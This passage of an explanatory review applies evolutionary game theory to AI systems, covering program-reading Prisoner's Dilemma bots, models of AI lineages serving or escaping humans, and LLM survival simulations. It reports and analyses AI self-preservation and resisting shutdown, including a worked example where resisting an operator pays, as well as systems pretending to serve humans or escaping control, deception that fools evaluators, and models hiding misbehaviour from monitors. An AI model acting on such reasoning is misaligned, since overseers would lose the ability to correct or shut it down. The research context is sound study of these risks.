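0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20 per cent.

Without the tag, the strategy would lose to ALLD whatever its share of the population. But if the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with each other, they average 3 instead of 1 among themselves, and the threshold for the tagged strategy rises to 9/13, or about 69 per cent. Recognition gives a large advantage only while just one side has it. Adami and Hintze expect that advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can copy the tag or evolve better ways of recognising each other.

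A strategy can treat its own kind well without recognising it. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) identifies generous zero-determinant strategies, which forgive opponents that defect. These strategies resist replacement in all but the smallest populations and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy. In contests that Knight and colleagues ran, winning individual matches helped little in larger populations. One extortionate strategy ranked 16th of 164 as an invader in a population of two, but 145th in a population of 14.

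### Sacrificing members for a team-mate

A group of programs can use recognition to concentrate payoffs on a few members. In a 2004 competition marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 of the 223 programs. The Southampton programs recognised each other by a sequence of five to ten opening moves. One then cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected, which gave the defector the highest possible score. Against outsiders, they kept defecting to hold down their rivals' scores. Southampton programs took the top three places, while many of the team's other programs finished near the bottom.

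This worked because the tournament ranked individual programs. Once the two recognise each other, the exploiter gets 5 points a round and its helper gets 0, an average of 2.5, while two cooperators average 3. If selection acted on these scores, helpers with a separate strategy would die out and leave the exploiters without support. A single inherited rule that assigned the roles at random could preserve both, just as one honeybee genome can produce both queens and workers. But a lineage with this rule would do worse than one whose members cooperated, unless scoring 5 points led to more than twice as many offspring as scoring 3. That can happen when only the highest scorers reproduce.

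### Programs that read each other

Mimicry is possible because a player can copy a signal without copying the behaviour it advertises. Moshe Tennenholtz ruled this out in his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program before choosing a move. If both players submit the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect", each gets 3 in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player changes anything in the text, the other's program defects and the player who made the change gets at most 1.

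Neither player can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is at a Nash equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. He showed that programs can support any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, reached a similar result for players who learn each other's strategies by talking. Their result requires players to observe strategies with certainty. If a player could display one program and run another, mimicry would again be possible.

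The exact-copy program is an ESS in the strict sense, which no rule of play can be in an ordinary repeated game without mistakes. Copies earn 3 points against each other, while any program with a different text earns at most 1 against them. Programs that differ only in unused instructions can't spread by drift, because the other player reads those instructions even if they never affect a move. The exact-copy program also spreads among simple defectors from any starting share, because it earns 1 point against them, as they do against each other, and 3 against its copies.

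However, the original defects even against a copy that behaves the same way but has an extra space or a renamed variable. When two such versions compete, whichever has more than half the population drives out the other. If ten versions are equally common, players average 1.2 points instead of 3.

Copying errors make it harder for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself to persist. Suppose fitness equals payoff, some copies contain an otherwise harmless change, and no two altered copies are alike. If 5 per cent of copies are altered, selection can keep the original at about 92 per cent of the population. If more than about 27 per cent are altered, selection can't maintain the original. Like the fast-copying digital organisms, the program occupies a narrow fitness peak, where almost any change lowers fitness.

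Later programs respond to what the other program will do, however it is written. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues described FairBot, which searches for a proof that its partner will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove that both cooperate. The argument still works if the two FairBots are written differently, and Andrew Critch later extended it to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

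Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one cooperates outright and the earlier ones copy it in turn. With ε = 0.05, the chain involves 20 decisions on average. The program also cooperates with a defector 5 per cent of the time, which raises the defector's average from 1 point to 1.2.

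Tolerating harmless variants also lets harmful ones back in. FairBot cooperates with ALLC, so the two earn the same and ALLC can drift into a FairBot population, after which defectors can invade. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its partner would defect against ALLD. PrudentBot therefore exploits ALLC, but it cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot can drift into a PrudentBot population. Once FairBot has replaced PrudentBot, ALLC can drift in too. A steady supply of ALLC mutants would slow FairBot's drift, because PrudentBot earns 5 points from each of them and FairBot only 3.

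## Models and simulations of competing AI systems

An AI system that relies on people to restart it after a failure may last longer if it has been useful to them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when natural selection among AI systems would favour being useful to people, even though this takes resources away from making copies. The paper is a draft dated 18 November 2026, and its results come from mathematics and simulation, not observations of real systems.

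### Serving humans as insurance

The AI population in Lo and Zhao's model consists of lineages. The instances in a lineage share model weights and infrastructure and follow the same inherited policy. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year. In each cycle, an instance either puts all its resources into making more instances or gives up a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour "self-directed" and the second "aligned". The inherited policy is the probability f that an instance provides the service.

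In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m instances and a human-serving one leaves m(1 − c). But with probability p, a failure hits every instance at once. An instance then leaves h_A successors through the lineage's own efforts, plus h_H more if humans help to restore it. Humans help an instance that served them with probability s and one that did not with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. A lineage's long-run growth rate per cycle is

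p log[ h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H ] + (1 − p) log[ m(1 − cf) ].

The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds from one cycle to the next. A lineage that triples for ten cycles and then falls to zero has no descendants, however high its average growth was.

Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives the share of human-serving activity that makes this rate as high as possible. If s is above one half and humans offer no rewards in normal cycles, the share is

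p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. Lo and Zhao name the three terms:

- The hedge, p/c, is the value of serving humans as insurance. It rises with the probability of failure and falls with the cost of the service.
- Leakage, (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1), comes from help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. They get some of the insurance without paying for it.
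- Substitution, (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1), comes from the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human help less valuable.

The hedge term comes from the case where humans never make mistakes and the lineage can't restore itself. The growth rate is then highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to cf = p, so the lineage gives up a share of its resources equal to the probability of a failure.

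Suppose failures hit 2 per cent of cycles (p = 0.02) and the service costs 10 per cent of an instance's resources (c = 0.1). All figures in this table are percentages:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration relative to human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Human-serving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 95 | 0 | 20 | 5.4 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 95 | 10 | 20 | 5.4 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
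| 85.5 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Selection favours devoting at most 20 per cent of activity to humans. It favours devoting none if targeting accuracy is about 85.5 per cent or less, even when the lineage depends entirely on human help. A lineage also gains less from being useful as its capacity to restore itself grows. Once that capacity reaches about 20 per cent of the human capacity, selection favours devoting no activity to humans, even when humans never make mistakes.

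Rewards in normal cycles are much more effective than help after failures. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a reward worth 5 per cent of an instance's normal output raises the human-serving share from 20 to 40 per cent. A reward of 10 per cent fully offsets what an instance gives up by serving humans, and a lineage then does best by serving them all the time, however well it can restore itself. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in the role of relatedness.

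### When lineages rely on themselves

A lineage might also spend some of its output on its own recovery, for example by paying for backups. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours whichever form of insurance yields more restoration per unit of output. With c = 0.1 and perfect targeting, one unit spent on humans yields restoration worth ten times h_H. If a unit spent on self-restoration yields more, serving humans disappears altogether, and the lineage spends the same 2 per cent of its output on its own recovery instead.

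Growth in the AI population can have a similar effect without any new technology. If humans have a fixed total capacity for restoration, less help is available to each instance as the population grows, but each instance can still restore itself as well as before. Lo and Zhao prove that if a purely self-directed lineage can grow without human help, the favoured share eventually falls to zero and stays there.

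Humans may also stop targeting their help. Checking what AI systems have done takes effort, and people who never check may still benefit from the services that checking encourages. If everyone benefits equally, those who check do worse overall because only they spend the effort, and selection among humans removes the habit of checking.

Humans could instead punish self-directed systems by limiting how far they replicate. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system in a setting without failures or rewards: those that serve humans, those that ignore them, those that pretend to serve them, and those that escape human control to replicate. In their example, serving humans reduces an instance's offspring by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent, while inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. Serving humans wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent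 of an instance's offspring. If the penalty is weaker, systems that ignore humans do better, and if it is stronger, pretending does better because inspectors sometimes punish systems that do serve humans.

Lo and Zhao don't claim to know the real values of these quantities, and they single out the probability of a shared failure as highly uncertain. To see how demanding the conditions are, they drew 400,000 sets of illustrative values, assuming that lineages could not restore themselves. Selection favoured some service to humans in 7.9 per cent of the sets. In 2.4 per cent, it favoured enough service to outweigh the modelled harm from self-directed activity. Adding a normal-cycle reward of 20 per cent raised the second figure to 36.4 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not probabilities of what will happen.

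### Why growth-optimal does not mean evolutionarily stable

Lo and Zhao call the share with the highest long-run growth rate "growth-optimal", whereas an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is defined by how it performs against rare invaders. In Lo and Zhao's basic model, a lineage's growth depends on its own policy and on human responses, but not on what other lineages do, so the growth-optimal lineage would outgrow its rivals whether it was common or rare.

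The result also depends on measuring fitness by long-run growth. This example again uses p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, with perfect targeting, no self-restoration, h_H = 1 and m = 1.5. An entirely self-directed lineage multiplies by 1.47 per cycle on average, and one that serves humans 20 per cent of the time by about 1.44. The self-directed lineage has the higher average, but it disappears at the first failure, which happens after 50 cycles on average.

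If long-run growth counts as fitness, the growth-optimal share does pass the invasion test, as long as lineages don't affect one another. A variant that isn't in Lo and Zhao's paper shows what can change when they do. Suppose humans divide a fixed pool of restoration equally among the human-serving instances of all lineages. Let K be the size of the pool per AI instance. If residents serve humans with probability f and a rare lineage does so with probability g, the rare lineage grows at the rate

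p log[ h_A + gK/f ] + (1 − p) log[ m(1 − cg) ].

The ESS is the value of f for which the best g is f itself:

f = (p/c) / [ 1 + (1 − p)h_A/K ].

With self-restoration at 20.4 per cent of K, this gives one sixth. At the same ratio of self-restoration to human help, the growth-optimal share in Lo and Zhao's model is zero. Serving humans survives in the variant because each instance that does it receives a larger part of the pool when fewer others do.

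A growth-optimal policy may not become common soon, either. In the example with m = 1.5, a lineage that serves humans 20 per cent of the time grows only about 0.4 per cent faster per cycle than one that serves them 10 per cent of the time. If the faster-growing lineage starts with one hundredth as many instances, Lo and Zhao's lower bound implies that it needs nearly 1,200 cycles on average to catch up. That is more than 290 years even if a cycle lasts only three months, assuming nothing else changes.

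The basic model also assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently, so whenever a failure comes, some have served humans. Lo and Zhao also consider the case in which all instances make the same choice in each cycle. Mixing then gives no protection, because the whole lineage may have chosen self-direction just before a failure. Except for exact ties, selection favours either always serving humans or never serving them. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, constant service wins only if targeting accuracy is at least 99.4 per cent, even when the lineage can't restore itself. With perfect targeting, it wins only if self-restoration is below about 0.6 per cent of human capacity.

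### Systems that design their successors

Lo and Zhao's lineages pass on a policy that changes little. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, assumes instead that each AI system designs its successor, which may have little in common with it. The preprint replaces the small, random and roughly reversible mutations of biological models with a family tree of programs. Humans choose how much computing power each program's successors receive, which is the program's fitness, but not which successors it proposes.

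A program's immediate fitness is a poor guide to its lineage's long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage has 3 members and B's has 2. From then on, A's lineage stays at 3 while B's doubles every generation, so B's is already larger after the second. Harris measures long-run success by the "lineage exponent", which averages a lineage's growth over all later generations. In this example, it is 1 for A and 2 for B.

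Harris also shows that average fitness need not rise. If each program designs just one successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent, there are no fitter programs to select and fitness can fall towards zero.

Programs can prevent this by preserving their own designs. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all just like it, then fitness concentrates on the highest reachable value. Suppose one in a hundred of A's successors is a locked copy with a fitness of 3. The locked line starts small but triples every generation, so it overtakes B's lineage in the twelfth.

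Under a weaker condition, which Harris calls η-preservation, each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. This doesn't ensure that later programs keep the good design, and it guarantees only that long-run growth is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.2 per generation.

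Harris's theorem assumes that every program can preserve its design by copying itself. It doesn't show that selection will produce this ability. The copying preserves a design rather than any running program.

How humans allocate computing power also affects which traits selection favours. If they reward capability but can be deceived about it, a program's fitness may be the sum of its real capability and its success at deception. A program that scores 5 for capability and 3 for deception is then fitter than one that scores 6 and 1. Harris concludes that evolution would favour both traits, and suggests allocating resources by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement.

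*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated populations with inheritance and mutation. In most cases, the population ended up with deceptive models that scored well on tests but had little of the value the tests were meant to measure. Neither better evaluators nor adaptive tests alone prevented this without a large loss of fitness. Only combining the two significantly improved results on fitness, deception and true value together.

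### Lineages that decide how many copies to run

Vallier's preprint *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (2025) centers on AI systems that plan their own replication in response to competitors, which neither Harris nor Lo and Zhao allow. It defines a "strategic replicator" as a lasting lineage with a goal, a budget and the ability to start and shut down instances. An outside process, such as a market, gives more capacity to lineages that earn a higher return on the computing power they use.

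In this theory, the player is the lineage, which creates and shuts down instances as needed. Shutting down an instance can be part of a successful strategy if its computing power would produce a higher payoff elsewhere. In that case, an instance that resisted shutdown would lower the lineage's payoff, so there is no general reason for each instance to protect itself.

Vallier claims that average fitness keeps rising under certain conditions, and that selection eliminates inferior types. Harris finds that average fitness can fall, but under a different assumption about new designs. Vallier assumes that innovation is rare, so selection mostly sorts types that already exist. In Harris's model, every generation can bring new designs, and selection can't make up for a steady supply of worse ones.

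According to another of Vallier's theorems, a system that can change its goals, the rules of selection and the way it replicates without any restriction can leave any stable state, so stability requires limits on the changes it can make. Vallier reports that the proof checker Lean has fully verified two of the theory's seven main laws, and that the other five rest on standard mathematical results taken as axioms. Lean can verify that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe AI systems.

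| Assumption | Lo and Zhao | Harris | Vallier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competes | Lineages with a fixed probability of serving humans | Lines of successive designs | Lineages that choose which instances to run, and how many |
| Where new types come from | Most results start with all types present | Each program designs its successor | Rare innovations |
| What determines growth | Output, human help and self-restoration | Computing power that humans allocate | Return on computing power |
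| Whether AI systems respond to each other | No | No | Yes |

None of the three theories tests a self-preservation strategy in the repeated games used in the survival models. In all three, a lineage or a design persists rather than an individual running copy.

### Language models in a world with limited energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, also placed large language model agents in a simulation adapted from Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which agents compete for food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid and died if they ran out of energy. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150, while each energy source provided 50.

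Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest from May 2025. At each step of the simulation, a language model received a description of the surroundings and chose what to do. The instructions did not set survival as a goal, but they mentioned that agents die without energy and can kill others to take their energy.

The harshest test put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Masumori and Ikegami repeated it after adding a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or with sharing:

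| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" wording | Shared, "game" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami describe larger models as more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not attack in this test, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

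The percentages and the reported variation fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five trials with the original wording and in one with the game wording. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the original attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally show that the behaviour depends on how the prompt describes the situation.

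In another test, agents had to collect a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o mini did so half the time. When a poison zone lay in the way, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in a third of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83.3 per cent, and the remaining three models always complied.

The safe path is a useful control because it shows that most agents could do the task and that the danger changed their behaviour. But the prompt included a warning that agents would die soon after stepping into the poison. An agent may have turned back to preserve itself, or because it predicted that it would die before reaching the treasure.

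None of these behaviours evolved during the experiment. The agents could reproduce, and in a separate run with GPT-4o mini and plenty of energy, their numbers grew exponentially. But the offspring ran on the same model with the same instructions, so selection had no inherited differences to act on. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival-related patterns from human writing. If so, any evolution that shaped these behaviours took place in humans.

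### Cooperation under survival pressure

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) asked how the difficulty of surviving affects cooperation. The title refers to a finding in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. In the main experiment, 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a 9-by-9 grid, where they could gather food, trade, rest, train or attack. Each turn, every agent lost a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, and an agent died when it had none left. A game lasted up to 60 turns.

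The study comprised 22 runs, but only six varied upkeep while keeping the supply of food constant:

| Upkeep | Turns played | Trades | Trades per turn | Attacks | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 11 | 0.18 | 76 | 3 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 85 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 63 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 0.48 | 61 | 2 |
| 6 | 58 | 16 | 0.28 | 39 | 1 |
| 7 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 19 | 1 |

In Pasichnyk's games, the low number of trades at an upkeep of 7 reflects early deaths more than a reluctance to cooperate. That game ended after 20 turns, which left less time to trade. Its agents traded about twice as often per turn as agents with an upkeep of 2, and also more often per action (8 of 201 actions, compared with 11 of 648). Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure because the total number of trades is highest at an upkeep of 5, but the totals also depend on how long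 each game lasted.

The peak comes from a single game, since only the lowest upkeep level had a second run. Still, the early deaths fit the finding from survival games that danger can end partnerships before cooperation brings much benefit.

Pasichnyk also ran one low-upkeep game in which agents competed to reproduce. The agents made no attacks, compared with 76 in an ordinary game with the same upkeep. But the reproduction game also used a smaller grid, ended after 40 turns and let agents send messages, so the absence of attacks could have several causes.

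That game came closer to evolution because the three agents born in it inherited a mixture of their parents' strength, speed and other attributes, with some mutation. They did not inherit a way of playing, since the same language model made every decision, and each new game started from scratch. The simulation therefore shows how one model responds to different conditions, but not which strategies those conditions would select.

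### Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments between language models

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which selection changed the population. Language models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with Axelrod's payoffs, against ten standard strategies such as Tit for Tat (TFT) and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). The models knew the payoffs and the probability that the match would end after each round, and they had instructions to maximise their total score.

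The main tournaments began with two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models, or 24 players in all. Everyone played everyone else, which took 276 matches. The number of copies of each strategy then changed according to

new copies = old copies × (score per move / average score per move)²,

after rounding and an adjustment to keep the population at 24. Each tournament had five such phases.

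Squaring the relative score makes selection much stronger. A strategy with two copies and a score 20 per cent above average gets 2 × 1.2² = 2.88 copies, which rounds to three. Without the square, it would get 2.4, which rounds to two. With the square, a strategy with two copies dies out if it scores less than half the average.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments and collected almost 32,000 decisions with written explanations. They compared two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two newer ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each pair played one tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round and one with a 25 per cent chance. Of the other three tournaments, one raised the chance to 75 per cent, one added a player that moved at random in every phase, and the last included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

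The language models almost always survived. The exception was a tournament in which Gemini eliminated the OpenAI model and all but one of its other rivals. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a defection, and it did better than the OpenAI model when they played each other.

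The poor results of persistent cooperators in hostile conditions fit the theory. A 75 per cent chance of ending after each round means that the continuation probability, δ, is 0.25, well below the 0.5 that TFT needs to resist defectors. A player that keeps cooperating in such a short game should therefore do worse than one that adjusts.

Inheritance here means that a successful model gets more copies in the next phase. The model doesn't change, and its copies start each match with no memory of previous matches. Selection can therefore favour Gemini's way of playing over an OpenAI model's, but it can't produce a more cautious or more forgiving Gemini.

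Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the models identical prompts, an important control. But they left Gemini at its default randomness setting and set the others to 0.7, so the comparison between companies isn't perfectly matched. They also ran each of the four main combinations only once, and in a population of 24, one lucky match or one rounding step can affect which strategies survive.

The tournaments measure success in a mixed population, not evolutionary stability. At the start, each player met a copy of itself in only one of its 23 matches, whereas an established strategy mostly meets copies of itself. The standard strategies also did not include always-defect (ALLD) or always-cooperate (ALLC), the two simplest invaders to test.

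A test of stability would start with 23 copies of one model and one copy of another, as Knight and colleagues did with simpler strategies, and repeat the contest many times with different invaders. It would also need current models. Neither Payne and Alloui-Cros nor the two studies of simulated worlds tested a model released in 2026, so their results may not describe the systems companies now use.

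## Whether the results carry over to real AI systems

The claim that selection will favour self-preserving AI systems rests so far on argument, since the models and simulations of competing systems leave out much of how companies build and retire real ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, set out the best-known version. In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, an AI researcher and two evolutionary biologists, warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Applied to self-preservation, the argument has three premises:

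1. AI systems differ in how strongly they preserve themselves.
2. Later systems inherit these differences, at least in part.
3. The more self-preserving systems last longer or get copied more.

These are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, applied to one trait. Hendrycks gives the example of two AI systems, one that operators can easily switch off and one so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would cause trouble. Operators are more likely to switch off the first, which leaves the second to spread. He adds that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. That goes too far, because people can maintain and copy a program that does nothing to preserve itself, as they do with spreadsheets.

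Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let z be a system's degree of self-preservation, w the number of copies or successors it leaves, and Δz the average difference between a system and its successors. With w̄ as the average of w, the average degree of self-preservation changes from one generation to the next by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

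The left-hand term is the effect of selection, which is positive if systems with more self-preservation leave more successors. The right-hand term covers everything that changes between a system and its successors, including what developers change on purpose. Selection can therefore favour self-preservation while redesign removes it, so the conclusion follows only if the sum of the two terms is positive.

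### Surviving in order to reach a goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached a similar conclusion in 2008 without relying on selection. He argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once someone has switched it off. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's slogan for this is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside as a separate one, since it applies to a single agent with no rivals, copies or descendants.

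Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task, and there is a 20 per cent chance that an operator will switch it off first. If the agent can remove that risk by giving up 1 point, resisting is worthwhile, because it gains 2 points on average and loses only 1. But if another copy would finish the task just as well, the agent loses nothing by being switched off, and resisting wastes a point. Under Omohundro's argument, the agent therefore has a reason to make sure something reaches the goal, which may or may not require its own survival.

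A virus has no goals and can't plan, but it can still evolve ways to avoid destruction through selection. An agent with an excellent reason to resist shutdown won't become more common unless it leaves more copies or successors than other agents do.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the goals of digital systems are narrow, depend on context and involve no notion of a self. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) adds that Omohundro's kind of argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. A chess program, for example, tries to win but has no reason to stop anyone unplugging it, because it considers only moves on the board. However, the argument requires an agent whose plans cover the world outside its task, including what its operators might do, and doesn't require a sense of self or a fear of death. An agent that runs software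 and handles email for weeks is closer to meeting that requirement than a chess program is.

Hendrycks combines the two arguments when he says that many AI agents will develop self-preservation because they need to keep functioning to achieve their goals. Agents would then acquire the trait through planning, and selection would spread it. But if every capable agent preserved itself to the same degree, selection would have no differences to act on. In that case, Omohundro's argument could be right even though selection explained none of the agents' self-preservation.

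### Variation among a few model families

Hendrycks expects many kinds of AI agent, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different purposes. He imagines less responsible companies replacing the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Researchers have tested how various models respond to the prospect of shutdown. Such tests can reveal differences between models, but they don't show selection acting on those differences, because they don't measure which models people later keep, copy or build on.

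There can be far fewer variants than running agents. Lo and Zhao cite a report that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If agents like these share the same weights and instructions, they are all copies of one variant, and stopping half of them would not change the next generation.

Differences between model families matter more, but only a few families compete at the frontier, and a strategy can take over such a small population by chance. Suppose there are five families and self-preservation has no effect on their success. There is still a one in five chance that the most successful family is also the most self-preserving. If developers then build mainly on that family, self-preservation will become more common by coincidence.

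A trait can also spread because it comes with another trait that people want, which biologists call hitchhiking. If the family of AI systems that writes the best computer code also resists shutdown, its success will make resistance more common even though customers chose it for its code. The Price equation would show a positive effect of selection, because systems with more self-preservation would leave more successors. Testing whether self-preservation caused the success would require comparing systems that differ in self-preservation but are otherwise equally useful.

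### What later systems inherit

Hendrycks considers inheritance easy to establish. Developers copy earlier systems, modify them, imitate their behaviour, or reuse their architecture, data and training environments. Any of these makes a new system resemble an old one, and the Price equation doesn't require exact reproduction. But the resemblance has to include self-preservation. Two models can share an architecture and most of their training data and still respond very differently to shutdown because their later training differed.

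Copying the weights passes on everything the model has learned. Boudry and Friederich compare this with the copying of DNA, which makes about one error per 100,000 units before repair mechanisms correct most of these errors. Digital copying is so accurate that it creates almost no new variants. Most come from developers, who have some idea of what their changes will do.

Boudry and Friederich use this difference to question how Darwinian AI development is. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between paradigmatic and marginal cases of natural selection. In a paradigmatic case, individuals inherit their traits from a small number of parents, and evolution proceeds by small, undirected changes. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival families.

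Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, is an example of such borrowing. The new model has its own weights but takes on some of the older model's behaviour, and it can learn from several models at once. Which behaviour it takes on depends on the training data and on the new model. A trait can therefore outlast the model family in which it arose, and a family can continue after its developers have replaced most of its traits. This means we can infer little about whether a rule of play will survive from whether its family does.

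Deliberate changes can also cancel the effect of selection. Suppose that systems that resist removal leave 1.2 successors for each one that other systems leave, and that retraining removes the resistance from a tenth of those successors. Resistant systems spread while they are rare, then settle at 40 per cent of the population. If retraining removes the resistance from more than one successor in six, resistant systems disappear despite their advantage.

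Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that retraining already works this way. He says AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by training against it in later releases, and cites improving scores on alignment tests. But scores can improve while the behaviour remains. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In the example above, retraining that only hides the tendency would leave resistant systems with their full advantage.

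Design can also speed up evolution in whichever direction the designers choose. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, says that AI systems could inherit what earlier systems learned, and could improve by design without waiting for useful random mutations. Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems that redesign themselves would also use foresight, so selection would still not be blind. This is only partly reassuring, because a system that valued its own continuation could use its foresight to preserve itself.

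### Who decides which systems get copied

The most serious disagreement is about whether self-preserving systems get copied more. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, so meeting the conditions doesn't show that selection will favour selfishness. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for selection without human guidance.

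They define a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Such a population can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But in a domesticated population, self-preservation spreads only if it helps a system meet people's selection criteria, or if people fail to notice and remove it.

Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do neither. Boudry describes their examples, Tierra and the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine. Tierra was a digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved that exploited other programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code to produce new agents. Müller and colleagues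 think it comes close to an ecosystem, but Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce successors.

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that animal breeding is a poor guide to AI. Farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, which didn't affect how easily they could control a cow. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans can control other species because they have more of it. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But those programs improved only at chess. A better test would be whether agents become harder to control as they improve at tasks that involve people and computer networks.

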